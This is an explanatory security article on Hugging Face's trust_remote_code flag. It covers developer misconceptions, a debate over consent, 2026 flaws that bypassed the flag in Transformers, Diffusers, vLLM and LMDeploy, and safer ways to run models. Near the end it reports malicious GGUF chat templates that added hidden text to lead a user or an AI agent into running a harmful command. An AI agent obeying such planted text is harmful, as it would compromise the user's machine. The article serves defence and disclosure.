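Protections work only if users understand what they are agreeing to. To find out what developers think of the trust flag, Siddiq and colleagues searched for its two names, `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo`, on GitHub, Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers), and the Hugging Face and PyTorch forums. The GitHub search returned more than 13,000 problem reports and 4,000 proposed code changes, so they kept only the GitHub results with a search term in the title. Two of the researchers then picked out the relevant discussions.

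Their choices had a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. On this measure, 0 means that two people agreed no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they agreed perfectly. If each researcher had kept half of the discussions, for example, they would have agreed on about half by chance, and a kappa of 0.50 would mean that they agreed on 75%. Siddiq and colleagues call this moderate agreement, and a senior colleague settled the differences. The kappa measures only agreement on which discussions were relevant, not how consistently the researchers interpreted them.

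The researchers read each of the remaining 612 discussions and labeled the concerns in it, revising the labels until new discussions added nothing new. They arrived at six main categories.

| Category | What developers discussed |
|---|---|
| Compatibility | Models that fail to load through other tools, on hosting services or with a different version of the library |
| Avoiding custom code | Competitions that forbid it, and ways to edit a model's files so that it loads without the flag |
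| Official support | Requests for native support, and complaints about updates that break working programs |
| Misconceptions | Wrong beliefs about what the flag permits and where it applies |
| Security and trust | Fear of malicious code, and uncertainty about what trusting a model involves |
| Usability | Unclear error messages, poor documentation and doubt about where to set the flag |

Siddiq and colleagues report that many users believed the flag only lets the library read metadata, meaning descriptive information about the model. This is the most worrying misconception because someone who held it would think the flag was harmless and have no reason to hesitate before turning it on.

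Other developers thought that setting the flag also pinned the revision, or vice versa. A user who turns on the flag believing that it pins the revision will run whatever the author publishes next. Some assumed that the flag works the same way everywhere, although even `False` has different effects in Transformers and PyTorch Hub.

The study is good evidence that these beliefs exist but poor evidence of how common they are among users in general. Of the 612 discussions, 85% are GitHub problem reports (222) or proposed code changes (297), so most of the sample comes from people who maintain software or know it well enough to report a fault. None of the 23 discussions from PyTorch's forums was relevant. The search also found only people who mentioned the flag by name, so it missed anyone who had never heard of it because another program had turned it on.

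### Whether the flag amounts to informed consent

A user who turns on the flag has agreed, at least formally, to run the author's code. In *Security considerations for trust_remote_code=True*, users and developers of the Diffusers library discussed whether this consent is informed. The discussion began when one user asked whether the developers had considered the risks of the flag in a new pipeline loader, and compared the flag to running unchecked code straight from the internet.

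A participant called asomoza, giving a personal opinion, didn't see how consent could be "soft" when users have to add a specific setting with a specific value. In asomoza's view, nobody should copy code into a working system without understanding it. The flag also has a harmless everyday use, because people can keep their own code on the Hub and reuse it in several projects without running code from anonymous strangers.

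The user accepted that setting the flag is an explicit act but still considered it a soft form of consent. A wrapper library that calls the loader for people may turn the flag on without their knowledge. People may also copy the setting from an example without realizing that it runs code fetched live from the web. The user added that attackers had already exploited similar openings in npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages. The user thought the danger might be small for most people at the time but could grow with the number of repositories. The Qwen2 campaign in the autumn of 2026 confirmed this concern, since it needed only a flag that was already on.

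asomoza is right about users who read the documentation and the code before typing the flag. Installing a stranger's package from PyPI doesn't even require such a setting. But a Python programmer knows that a package is a program, while people who load a model may think of it as opening a data file, which is nearly right for most models on the Hub. The belief that the flag concerns only metadata is consistent with this view, and typing the flag doesn't correct that belief.

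If a wrapper has turned the flag on, the person whose machine runs the code hasn't decided to allow it and won't see the loader's prompt. Even users who follow the good advice to understand code before using it may miss the setting, which takes up part of one line in a wrapper that may have thousands.

Better warnings would help people who copy examples. Siddiq and colleagues found that the sample code on Hugging Face's model pages had no warning next to the flag, where someone copying the code would be most likely to notice one. A one-sentence warning could correct the belief about metadata.

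The `trust_remote_code` setting is a yes-or-no choice, so it can't tell the user what a particular model's code will do. A phone can offer separate permissions for the camera and the microphone because it can block either one. Transformers can't enforce such limits, so more detailed permissions would mislead users about how much control they have. The user has to learn about the code and its author in some other way before deciding. Someone who finds `trust_remote_code=True` in a colleague's script should therefore ask who put it there and what that person checked.

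## Whether refusing custom code keeps it from running

A user who leaves the trust flag off should not have to judge the author. Under Hugging Face's *Security Policy* for Transformers, users must set `trust_remote_code=True` to load models that come with their own code. Diffusers, the company's library for image generators, has the same rule. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) shows that the Diffusers loader normally stops at a repository with custom pipeline code and prints an error with the code's address and the setting that would allow it.

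The promise is only that a repository's Python files will not run unless the user agrees. It does not cover pickle files or a model trained to give bad answers. In 2026, researchers published a series of flaws that broke or weakened this promise, along with cases in which another program had allowed the code on the user's behalf.

Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalog, and a severity score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9 or above are critical.

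| Flaw | Software | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, or all before 5.3.0 (sources differ) | 5.3.0 | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-5241 (LightGlue) | Transformers | Before 5.5.0, or only 5.2.0 (sources differ) | 5.5.0 | 7.7 to 9.6 |
| CVE-2026-80047 (VU#456290) | Transformers | 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | 5.17.0 | 7.8, or 4.3 according to Hugging Face |
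| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM | 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.18.0 | 0.18.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-46517 and CVE-2026-46432 | LMDeploy | 0.12.3 and earlier | 0.13.0 | 7.8 |

A user with Transformers 5.17.0 and Diffusers 0.38.0, or anything newer, has all the fixes in the table for those two libraries.

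### Downloaded settings that overrode the user

Since version 4.50.0, released in March 2025, Transformers has been able to download kernels from the Hub, including fast versions of attention. These kernels come as Python packages, so using one means running downloaded code. In the versions affected by CVE-2026-4372, a setting in a model's configuration could determine which kernel the library fetched. A malicious repository could therefore make the library download and run an outside package containing any Python code.

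The part of the library that loaded kernels did not check the trust flag, so even a user who had set it to `False` got no prompt or warning. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, attributes the flaw to a combination of design mistakes: the library accepted settings from the downloaded file without filtering them, did not protect settings meant only for internal use, and ran the kernels without a sandbox.

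The sources disagree about how far back the flaw goes. OSV lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, by Pluto Security, the company that discovered the flaw, dates it to version 4.56.0, released on 29 August 2025. Pluto Security's range is more credible because the company identified the change that introduced the flaw, and because the library could not download kernels before 4.50.0. The difference doesn't matter to someone about to upgrade, but it does to someone checking for past exposure. For example, a colleague who loaded an unfamiliar model with version 4.55.2 in August 2025 would count as exposed under OSV's range but not under Pluto Security's.

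The flaw also required an optional package called `kernels`, which greatly reduces the number of people at risk. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions in the 27 weeks before the fix became widely available, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels` in the same period, less than 1% as many. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) repeats the 232 million figure.

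Like download counts for models, neither number is a count of machines. Pluto Security argues that the condition concentrated the risk rather than reducing it, because servers with graphics processors are the most likely to have the package and often hold valuable access keys. That is plausible, but the 232 million figure is a very poor guide to how many machines an attacker could have reached.

Pluto Security reported the flaw on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March. The library now ignores two internal settings if they come from a downloaded configuration. It also requires the trust flag for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's own kernel organization on the Hub.

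Requiring the flag is the stronger protection, because it would still apply if someone found another way to choose the kernel. A list of forbidden settings works only if the developers think of every dangerous one. Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted settings, which would block anything unfamiliar. That would be safer but hard to fit into the library's design, which requires configuration classes to accept settings they do not define.

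Even after the fix, Transformers can fetch kernels from Hugging Face's own organization with the flag off, so refusing custom code does not limit a user to code already on the machine. The user has to trust Hugging Face for these kernels, as for the library itself.

The LightGlue flaw, CVE-2026-5241, was a more direct mistake. LightGlue is a model that matches points between two pictures of the same scene. Its configuration can contain another model's configuration, which the loader reads in a separate step. In that step, the loader took permission to run custom code from the downloaded configuration instead of from the user. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241 python-transformers* (2026) explains that the repository could therefore override a user's explicit refusal and allow its own code to run.

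Even users who had never heard of LightGlue may have been exposed, because the loader picks the architecture from the downloaded configuration. The flaw became public on 3 June 2026.

The sources also disagree about which versions are affected. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists all versions before 5.5.0, but OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists only 5.2.0. GitLab's range must start too early, since the flaw cannot be older than the library's support for LightGlue. OSV's is probably too narrow, because 5.2.0 may just be the version in which someone confirmed the flaw. A range that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too broad, which only causes some unnecessary upgrades. A tool that checks installed software against OSV's range would not warn about 5.3.0 or 5.4.0.

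The severity scores also differ, although the descriptions are the same. OSV gives 7.7, GitLab gives 8.0, and *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026), a separate OSV entry for the same flaw, gives 9.6. The 9.6 score assumes that the attack is easy and could also disable a system. The other two assume that the attack is difficult, and the 7.7 score also assumes that the attacker already needs some access. Because scores depend on judgments about likely conditions, small differences between them are a poor basis for deciding which flaw to fix first.

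### Checks in the wrong place

The Diffusers loader had a working check, but it ran too early. The loader looked for custom code and checked the flag while downloading a repository's files. Later, it worked out which pipeline class it needed and imported the file that defined it, without checking the flag again. Any custom code that the download step missed could therefore run without permission.

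OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes three ways Diffusers could run custom code without the user's permission, tracked together as CVE-2026-44513. In the first, the user combined a model from one repository with a pipeline from another. Diffusers checked the model's repository, but the code it ran came from the pipeline's. In the other two, the model was already in a folder on the user's disk, so the loader skipped the download step and the check along with it. It could then run a pipeline from the Hub or custom components stored in the folder.

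In the affected versions of Diffusers, loading a repository from disk removed the protection of having the flag off. Careful users could therefore lose that protection by downloading a repository to look it over before loading it.

CVE-2026-44827 arose because the download step and the import step used different rules to decide whether a repository contained custom code, so the first step could miss code that the second would find. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44827* (2026) describes an attack that only required the victim to load the repository in the usual way. That makes it more worrying than cases where the user had to combine two repositories or load from a folder. In May 2026, the record listed a demonstration of the flaw but no attack on real users.

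In CVE-2026-45804, the loader downloaded and checked the configuration, then downloaded the remaining files in a separate request. By default, each request fetched the newest version of the repository, so if the repository changed between requests, the loader could approve one version and run code from another. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) classes this as a mismatch between the time of the check and the time of use, a well-known kind of programming error.

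*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attacker had a gap of only about 0.3 seconds in tests, and that users who already had the files were not exposed. That difficulty explains the lower score of 7.5. But Diffusers has around seven million downloads a month, and many people may be loading a popular repository at any given time, so an attack that is unlikely to work on any particular user could still reach some of them.

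Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran reported CVE-2026-44827 and CVE-2026-45804 to Hugging Face on 19 March 2026. The GitHub user Vancir reported the three variants of CVE-2026-44513. Hugging Face fixed all of them in Diffusers 0.38.0, which Zaban and Shani date to 30 April and Mascellino to 1 May. The advisory for CVE-2026-44513 followed on 7 May.

Zaban and Shani found a similar timing problem in Transformers, but it affects only users who have turned on the flag that allows custom code. Some loading routes look up the newest version of the code again after the user has agreed to run it, so the code that runs may be newer than the code the user read. The library prints its usual warning about new files but still runs them. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

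Because of another flaw, Transformers downloaded custom code before asking the user for permission, but it did not run the code if the user refused. The flaw affected custom generation code, the procedures that choose a model's next token. The library saved this code in the module cache, the folder from which Python imports custom files, and the file stayed on the disk after a refusal. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published the flaw on 1 September 2026 as VU#456290.

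The first version of CERT/CC's notice, *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected and reported no fix. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.17.0, released on 9 September. CERT/CC's revised notice of 24 September gives the affected range as 4.57.0 to 5.16.1. Anyone who read only the original notice would have wrongly concluded that version 5.10, for example, was safe.

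According to a Hugging Face statement in the revised notice, loading a model from a repository that contained custom generation code was enough to save the file in versions 4.57.0 to 4.57.6. From 5.0.0 onward, the file was saved only if the user's program asked for that code. Versions 4.52 to 4.56.2 had checked for permission before saving the file, so a later change introduced the flaw.

Hugging Face also disputes the flaw's severity. OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) scores it at 7.8, which assumes that an attacker could read, change and disable everything the user can. Hugging Face scores it at 4.3, arguing that the only effect is an unwanted file in a cache. The lower score fits the facts better, because CERT/CC itself states that the code did not run without consent.

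CERT/CC also sees a risk that the library could later run the saved file by mistake while loading a model the user trusts. Hugging Face replies that this cannot happen with Hub repositories, because the file's location includes the full commit hash of the repository it came from, so two repositories, or two versions of one, would never share a location. The company has invited the person who reported the flaw to demonstrate otherwise. Its argument matches how the module cache sorts files, and CERT/CC's notice gives no example of such a mix-up.

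The flaw can mislead people who check other people's work. Files in the module cache normally suggest that someone allowed custom code to run, but with an affected version, a file of custom generation code may be there even though the user refused. Hugging Face says users can safely delete the module cache, and that the library will rebuild it when needed without downloading any weights again.

### Programs that agree for the user

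A permission check doesn't protect users if the program calling the loader gives permission for them. In version 0.12.3 and earlier, LMDeploy, a toolkit for compressing and serving language models, passed `trust_remote_code=True` to Transformers in several places, and users could not change this. Transformers worked as designed, because its loader treats that setting as the user's permission.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026) reproduces an account from the person who reported the problem. The reporter says it is not a network attack, because the user chooses which model to load, and suggests a severity of 5.5 instead of the official 7.8. The reporter objects because other programs for running models, including vLLM, leave the flag off until the user turns it on. Someone following a tutorial with one of those programs can mistype a repository's name without running a stranger's code, but the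 same mistake in LMDeploy could run it.

The reporter's lower score is reasonable for a person who runs LMDeploy on a personal computer and picks each model carefully, but less so for a shared service. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46432* (2026), a separate advisory on the same behavior, describes an attacker who can control which model the service loads. If a company lets its customers or staff choose a model by name, it also lets them run code on its server.

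OSV's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026), updated on 28 October 2026, lists version 0.13.0 as the fix. Early advisories reported that no fix was available, and some copies of them still do.

vLLM did offer its users a choice but did not always respect it. From version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0, the code for two model families, NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5, turned the flag on when it loaded parts of those models. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026), published in March 2026, this happened even if the user had explicitly refused custom code. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) connects the flaw to earlier repairs of the same protection in vLLM. Those repairs had corrected individual places in the program and left others open.

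vLLM's users were in some ways worse off than LMDeploy's. Someone who reads LMDeploy's documentation and finds no option to refuse custom code has at least a chance of noticing the problem. A vLLM user who had set the option to `False` had every reason to think that the matter was settled.

Searching a user's own scripts for `trust_remote_code=True` would not have revealed either problem, because the setting was inside the installed program. Anyone reviewing how a colleague loaded a model therefore needs to know what the colleague typed, which program called the loader, and which version of that program it was.

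### Where the check belongs

Most of these flaws arose because custom code could be loaded by several routes. It might come from the model's own repository, a second repository, a local folder or a mirror. If each route has its own check, every check has to be correct, and a programmer who adds a route has to remember to add a check for it. Until June 2026, for example, Transformers had no such check for custom generation code in a local folder.

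Hugging Face fixed CVE-2026-44513 in Diffusers 0.38.0 by moving the check from the download step into the one function that every load of custom code passes through before the import. The check now applies whether the files came from the Hub, a mirror or the user's disk, and any new route that uses this function gets it automatically. All three variants of the vulnerability now end in an error.

Checking immediately before the import also removes the need to predict which file will run, because the program has already determined it. This avoids the problems in both CVE-2026-44827 and CVE-2026-45804. In the first, the prediction was wrong because the two steps followed different rules. In the second, the prediction was correct when the loader made it but wrong a fraction of a second later.

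VU#456290 supports the same conclusion. The library checked permission after saving the file but before running it, and the result was an unwanted file on the disk. Diffusers checked early and did not protect the import itself, so a mistake could give an attacker control of the user's account. Ideally, a library would check before saving the file and again before running it, but the check before running it matters most.

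An early check is still convenient because it can reject a repository as soon as the configuration arrives, before the user has spent an hour downloading weights. A library can keep the check as long as its security does not depend on it.

Moving the check to the import works only if all downloaded code passes through the same place, and in CVE-2026-4372 it did not. Kernels had their own loading function, which called a separate package, so even a perfect check on custom model classes would have missed them. Hugging Face had to add the flag requirement to the kernel loader as well. Any future feature that downloads and runs code by a new method will need the same requirement.

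The check also has to use the user's own choice. In the LightGlue flaw, the nested loading step checked the flag, but the flag's value came from the repository. In LMDeploy and vLLM, the value came from the program's developers. The safe design takes the user's choice once, passes it unchanged to every later step, and never lets a downloaded file or an intermediate program replace a refusal with permission. A configuration can reasonably report that a model needs custom code, but it should not determine whether that code may run.

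### What the flag is still worth

The flaws justify Pluto Security's advice not to rely on the flag alone. But the flag still blocks the ordinary route for running an author's Python files. The Qwen2 imitations depended on that route, as did the custom code in the AI agent's attack that ThreatRoundup describes.

Getting around the flag is harder. The attacker needs a victim with a vulnerable version and often something more, such as the `kernels` package, an unusual way of loading a pipeline, or good timing. The researchers who found these flaws demonstrated them, but neither they nor the public advisories describe an attack that used one against real users. This is only modest reassurance, because a victim may notice little when code runs without a prompt or warning, and some attacks could have gone undetected.

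The protection also depends on how quickly people upgrade, and many are slow. Downloads of fixed Transformers versions did not overtake those of versions vulnerable to CVE-2026-4372 until 5 April 2026, a month after the fix. Nearly three months after the fix, Pluto Security still counted seven to eight million downloads of vulnerable versions a week, about 23% of the total. Most of these users probably didn't have the `kernels` package, but they were also missing any other security fixes released since.

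One reason is that users did not know they had to upgrade. The release notes for version 5.3.0 listed a security vulnerability among kernel fixes, without its severity or any reference to the trust flag. The public advisory came 81 days after the fix. Delaying the details of a flaw can give users time to upgrade before attackers learn how it works, but only if users have a reason to upgrade. Here the code change was already public and labeled a security fix in its title, so an attentive attacker could have studied it before most users had heard about the flaw.

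CERT/CC took the opposite risk with VU#456290, publishing the flaw four weeks after notifying Hugging Face and eight days before a fix was available. Users knew what to avoid in the meantime, and the flaw was mild enough that early publication probably did little harm. Publishing a flaw as serious as CVE-2026-4372 before a fix was available would have been much more dangerous.

Another reason is that many people get Transformers inside a larger product or a container image, which has its own copy of the library. Fixes can take weeks to reach those copies. NVD's *CVE-2026-5241*, the US government's record of the LightGlue flaw, shows that Red Hat, a software company whose products include Transformers, added fixes for several versions of its OpenShift AI platform during July 2026, a month after the flaw became public. On 10 July, the record still listed other Red Hat products as affected,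 including the company's server for running models. Upgrading Transformers on a laptop would not have changed the copy inside any of these products.

`trust_remote_code=False` in a colleague's script is therefore good evidence of safe loading only when combined with the version of the library that ran, which may differ from the version on the colleague's machine today. If the model ran in a container, the relevant version is the one inside the container. If it ran through a program such as vLLM or LMDeploy, that program's version matters too.

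## Running a model without its author's code

A model's weights work with any program that performs the right computation, not just the author's. If someone else has implemented the architecture, the user can run the model with that code and leave the trust flag off. The user can look first to a newer version of the library they already have, then to programs with their own implementations, such as vLLM and llama.cpp, and then to files that store the computation as a graph.

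### How an architecture enters Transformers

A contributor adds an architecture to Transformers through a pull request, a public proposal to change the library's code. The contributor may be the model's author, a Hugging Face employee or a volunteer. According to Hugging Face's *Legacy model contribution*, the contributor gets the original code running, rewrites the architecture in the library's style, then gives both versions the same tokens and compares the results layer by layer. The outputs must agree to within 0.001. A larger gap usually means a specific mistake, such as a missing layer or position numbers that start in the wrong place.

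The Transformers team then reviews the proposal. Hugging Face now prefers contributors to write a short file that names the parts they reuse from other models and defines only what is new. According to Hugging Face, the library generates the full code from this file, and the maintainers review the short file. Some tests run automatically on every proposal. During the review, a maintainer starts the slower tests on graphics processors, according to Hugging Face's *Pull request checks*.

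These checks are mainly for correctness, and the guide doesn't ask for a security audit. But someone other than the author reads the new parts, and a network connection would be hard to explain in code that should only do arithmetic. The code on a user's machine also changes only when the user installs another version of the library.

The wait for native support ranges from days to months. The Next Web reports that Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in late October 2026, and Releasebot lists the model as the main addition to Transformers 5.22.0, released on 29 October. Support for DeepSeek-V3 took three months. Kimi K2.5 took at least as long. It was already public in March 2026, when OSV published the flaw in vLLM's code for it, and Hugging Face's *KimiK-2.5, KimiK-2.6, KimiK-2.7* dates the native version to 3 July. That version also covers K2.6 and K2.7, which share the architecture.

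A new model in a familiar family may still need new code. DeepSeek-V4 replaces V3's attention method and changes how the first few expert layers route tokens, so Transformers could not load it natively until version 5.8.0 (NewReleases, *Release v5.8.0*). Users can do little to speed up native support, but Hugging Face says requests with more activity move up the queue faster.

### Checking whether an upgrade is enough

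The user can start by taking the model type from the configuration and looking it up in the documentation for the newest version of Transformers. A model's page there often gives the date it was added to the library and an example of loading it. If the example loads the official repository without the trust flag, the library probably has its own code for the network.

Installing the new version in a separate Python environment is best, because an upgrade can break other projects. Version 5.21.0, for instance, raised the minimum Python version to 3.11. The user then loads the model with the flag set to `False`, so that loading stops with an error if the library lacks the architecture. Leaving the flag unset could instead bring up the prompt, which people may answer out of habit. After loading, the printed class names of the model and tokenizer should both begin with `transformers.models`.

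The presence of Python files in a repository doesn't show that the model still needs them. Authors often keep these files after the library adds native support, because people with older versions still depend on them. A published command that allows custom code doesn't prove that the model needs it either. vLLM's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, a set of instructions for running that model, turns on the flag that allows custom code, although vLLM and Transformers both have their own code for the architecture.

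The tokenizer may be the reason. Hugging Face recommends a converted standard tokenizer for these models, hosted in the personal account of the contributor who added them to Transformers. Using it avoids the Python tokenizer but means trusting one more person to have converted the vocabulary correctly.

The library can also load a model without an error and still run the wrong computation. With the flag off, for example, Transformers would load the weights of Alibaba-NLP's custom Qwen2 model into its built-in Qwen2 class, and any difference between the two classes would change the results without a warning. If a repository has an `auto_map` entry for an architecture that the library already supports, the user should find out what the custom version changes. Many model pages give sample inputs and expected outputs, which can be used as a quick test.

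### Inference engines

An inference engine is a program built to run trained models quickly, often for many people at once. vLLM, a popular one, has its own code for well over a hundred architectures, including DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4 and Snowflake's Arctic.

vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face* explains how the engine loads a model. It reads the configuration and looks for a class that can interpret the settings, first in vLLM, then in Transformers. If neither has one, it needs the author's configuration class and therefore the trust flag. It then looks up the name listed under `architectures` in its own table to find the code for the network. The tokenizer comes through the Transformers loader, which may need the author's Python as well.

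The weights need a separate check. vLLM prefers safetensors but falls back to PyTorch's older pickle-based format when a repository has nothing else.

Kimi K3 shows how much of a model's code an engine's developers can replace. Moonshot AI published the weights on 27 July 2026, and vLLM supported the model that day, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). vLLM's developers wrote their own versions of the network and the Python code that formats K3's conversations. Their launch command still turns on the trust flag, as does the sample code for Transformers on the model's Hugging Face page. The most likely reason in vLLM's case is K3's Python tokenizer.

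If vLLM has no code for an architecture, it automatically switches to the implementation in Transformers (vLLM, 2025). vLLM's *Supported Models* reports a speed loss of under 5%. This fallback works for language models, embedding models and models that combine text with images, but only if they use common kinds of attention. Hugging Face documents similar fallbacks in two other engines, SGLang and Text Generation Inference.

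vLLM can also run an author's custom model class through this fallback, if the user turns on the flag. This complicates the check that vLLM recommends, which is to print the type of the loaded model. A name that begins with `Transformers` shows that the engine is using the fallback, but the network's code could come from the library or from the author. To be sure that it came from the library, the user also needs to have kept the flag off, in a version of vLLM that respects that choice.

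vLLM's general example for loading models from ModelScope sets `trust_remote_code` to `True` whatever the model, so users who copy it may allow custom code that their model doesn't need. vLLM also supports a few architectures, such as BART, through plugins. These are separate packages, so installing one means trusting its developers as well.

Red Hat (2026) recommends checking the architecture's name against the list for the installed version of vLLM, because the online list describes the latest version by default. Google's Gemma 4, for example, is on the latest list, but vLLM 0.18.0, the version in release 3.4 of Red Hat's inference product, doesn't support it. When support is missing, the failure is usually obvious. In the forum thread *How to run Deep Seek OCR 2 in vllm*, a user got an error that named the architecture as unsupported. vLLM has since added support for it.

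Support on release day can require a special software build. At launch, Kimi K3 worked only in ready-made container images that included unfinished versions of other programs, so users had to trust everything packaged in those images. LMCache, which makes caching software for inference engines, told its users to expect support in a later stable version of vLLM, probably 0.26.1 or 0.27.

vLLM's answers may also differ slightly from those of Transformers. The project judges new implementations mainly by whether their output is sensible, not by strict agreement with other software, partly because faster methods and lower-precision arithmetic change the numbers a little. A user who compares the two should set the same sampling options in both. Transformers reads defaults from the repository's generation settings, while the vLLM function for generating text uses only the options that the user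 passes to it.

### llama.cpp and GGUF files

llama.cpp is an open-source program, written in C and C++, that runs language models on ordinary computers as well as servers. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular applications for running models at home, are built on it. It reads GGUF files, each of which combines a model's weights, vocabulary and settings. One of the settings names the architecture, and llama.cpp then runs its own code for that architecture. A GGUF file has no equivalent of `auto_map` that could point the program to the author's Python.

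llama.cpp can't run a new architecture until someone writes it in C++ and extends the script that converts models to GGUF. Until then, it stops with an error that the architecture is unknown. Conversion may still involve running the author's code, for example if the tokenizer exists only as a Python program. In that case, the person who makes the GGUF file takes the risk of running that code once, and people who download the file avoid it.

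Most people who make GGUF files also compress the weights by storing each number with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16 bits each but about 4 GB at 4 bits, which fits on many laptops. Compression loses some accuracy, so a poor answer could come from the compression, from a mistake in llama.cpp's version of the architecture, or from the model itself. Comparing a few answers with those of a less compressed file, or of the original model on a hosted service, can help identify the cause. It can also reveal a wrong position rule, which would not produce an error.

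Who made the file also matters, since anyone can convert a popular model and change it in the process. Using a file from the model's publisher or converting the model oneself avoids this problem.

GGUF files can be dangerous even though they hold no Python code. Düzgün, writing for the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, from two sources. The attackers had altered the chat template, the part of the file that formats a conversation for the model. The altered templates added text that the user could not see, to get the user, or an AI agent working for the user, to run a harmful command. Some of the files also contained hidden malware, which llama.cpp ignores when it loads the model.

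The five models had 2,428 downloads by the following day. The report's title calls these victims, but Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Downloading a file did no harm unless the user or an agent then ran the command. The low number of malicious models found is only limited reassurance, because a scan misses tricks it wasn't designed to detect.

Models with safetensors weights also have chat templates, so switching formats does not remove this risk. Users should be suspicious of any reply that contains an unexpected request to run a command, and should not let an agent that uses a model from an unknown source run commands unchecked. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, inspects a GGUF file without running it and can rebuild a clean copy with the same weights.

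### Saving the computation as a graph

A graph file, in a format such as ONNX or PyTorch's export format, also lets users run a model without its Python code. A tool usually makes the graph by tracing, which means running the Python code with a sample input and recording each numerical operation.

Suppose a function doubles two numbers, adds the results, and returns the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Someone traces it with 1 and 2, then runs both the function and the traced graph with −3 and 1.

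| Step | Tracing with 1 and 2 | Python with −3 and 1 | Graph with −3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double each number | 2 and 4 | −6 and 2 | −6 and 2 |
| Add the results | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| Replace a negative total with zero | Not needed, so not recorded | 0 | Missing |
| Result | 6 | 0 | −4 |

The graph gives the wrong answer because the sample input never reached the branch for negative totals. PyTorch's older tracing tool prints a warning in such cases but still produces a graph. Its newer export tool stops with an error, as it did for the function that chose between sines and cosines. The programmer can fix this example by replacing the branch with a single operation that takes the larger of the total and zero. The tool then records that operation whatever the sample input is, and the graph gives 0 when the input is −3 and 1.

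Tracing can also fix the size of the input. A graph traced with a 512-token text may accept only texts of that length, unless the person exporting it marks the length as variable. Test inputs should therefore vary in length and take different branches of the code.

When a model uses a hand-written kernel, a tracing tool records the call to the kernel but not the arithmetic inside it. Whoever exports the model can replace the kernel with standard operations, which may be slower, or keep it in the graph as a custom operator. The exported model is also difficult to train further, because a graph exported for inference usually leaves out what training needs.

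Both ONNX and PyTorch's export format allow custom operators. The graph normally contains only the operator's name and options, so the user has to install a separate library that implements the operator. That library is often compiled code, which is harder to read than Python, and it runs with the user's full permissions. The user doesn't have to set a trust flag to load it. If the library comes from the model's author, the user is still running the author's code. An ONNX file can also define a new operator as a combination of standard ones, which requires no extra library.

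PyTorch's export files require more caution than ONNX files. Depending on the version, parts of them may use pickle, and PyTorch can also package a model as compiled machine code. A user who receives such a file from a stranger should be as careful with it as with any program from a stranger.

Someone has to run the author's Python to make the graph. The user can avoid doing so if the publisher or another trusted party offers a finished graph. Otherwise, the user can export the graph once on an isolated machine and copy only the graph to the machine that will use it. This is worth the effort mainly for a model that will run many times. Before using the graph, the user can list its operators to confirm that they are all standard, then run it on a machine that has never held the author's files.

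### Who replaces the author

On each route, other people's code takes the place of the author's, and sometimes another person also handles the model's files along the way.

| Route | Whose code runs the network | Who else the user may have to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native support | Contributors to Transformers, after review by its maintainers | Whoever converted the tokenizer | Waiting for support |
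| vLLM's own implementation | Contributors to vLLM | The author, if the settings or tokenizer need custom code | Slightly different results |
| llama.cpp | Contributors to llama.cpp | Whoever made the GGUF file | Waiting, and lower accuracy if the file is compressed |
| Graph file | Developers of the program that runs the graph | Whoever exported the model, and the makers of any custom operators | Difficulty with branches, kernels and training |

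For someone who already uses Transformers, native support is the best choice because they already run the library's code and don't have to trust anyone new. Using vLLM or llama.cpp means trusting another project, but many people use and can inspect the code of both. Using a finished GGUF or graph file may mean trusting a single person whom nobody has checked, although a file with no custom operators or pickled parts gives that person much less access to the user's machine than a Python file would.

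A flaw in shared code can affect everyone who uses it, as with the 2026 flaws in Transformers and vLLM, but users can fix it by upgrading one program. On every route, users still depend on the model's author for the weights.

### Models with no alternative at release

Some new models can run only with their author's code at first, mostly those with a new architecture whose authors did not work with a library or engine before the release. vLLM (2026) lists years of joint work with Moonshot AI and says that release-day support is "rarely one pull request written after a release announcement". A university group with an unusual model for proteins or satellite images is unlikely to have such a relationship, and few outsiders may want the model enough to implement it themselves.

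The author of such a model can offer only one of these routes, a graph file, without waiting for another project, and only if the export tools can handle the architecture. Without a graph file, a user can wait for another project to support the model, choose one that is already supported, or pay a programmer to write an implementation. The programmer would probably still have to run the author's code to check the new implementation against it. A user who needs the model immediately will also have to run that code, and should first limit what it can do.

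## Loading custom code with less risk

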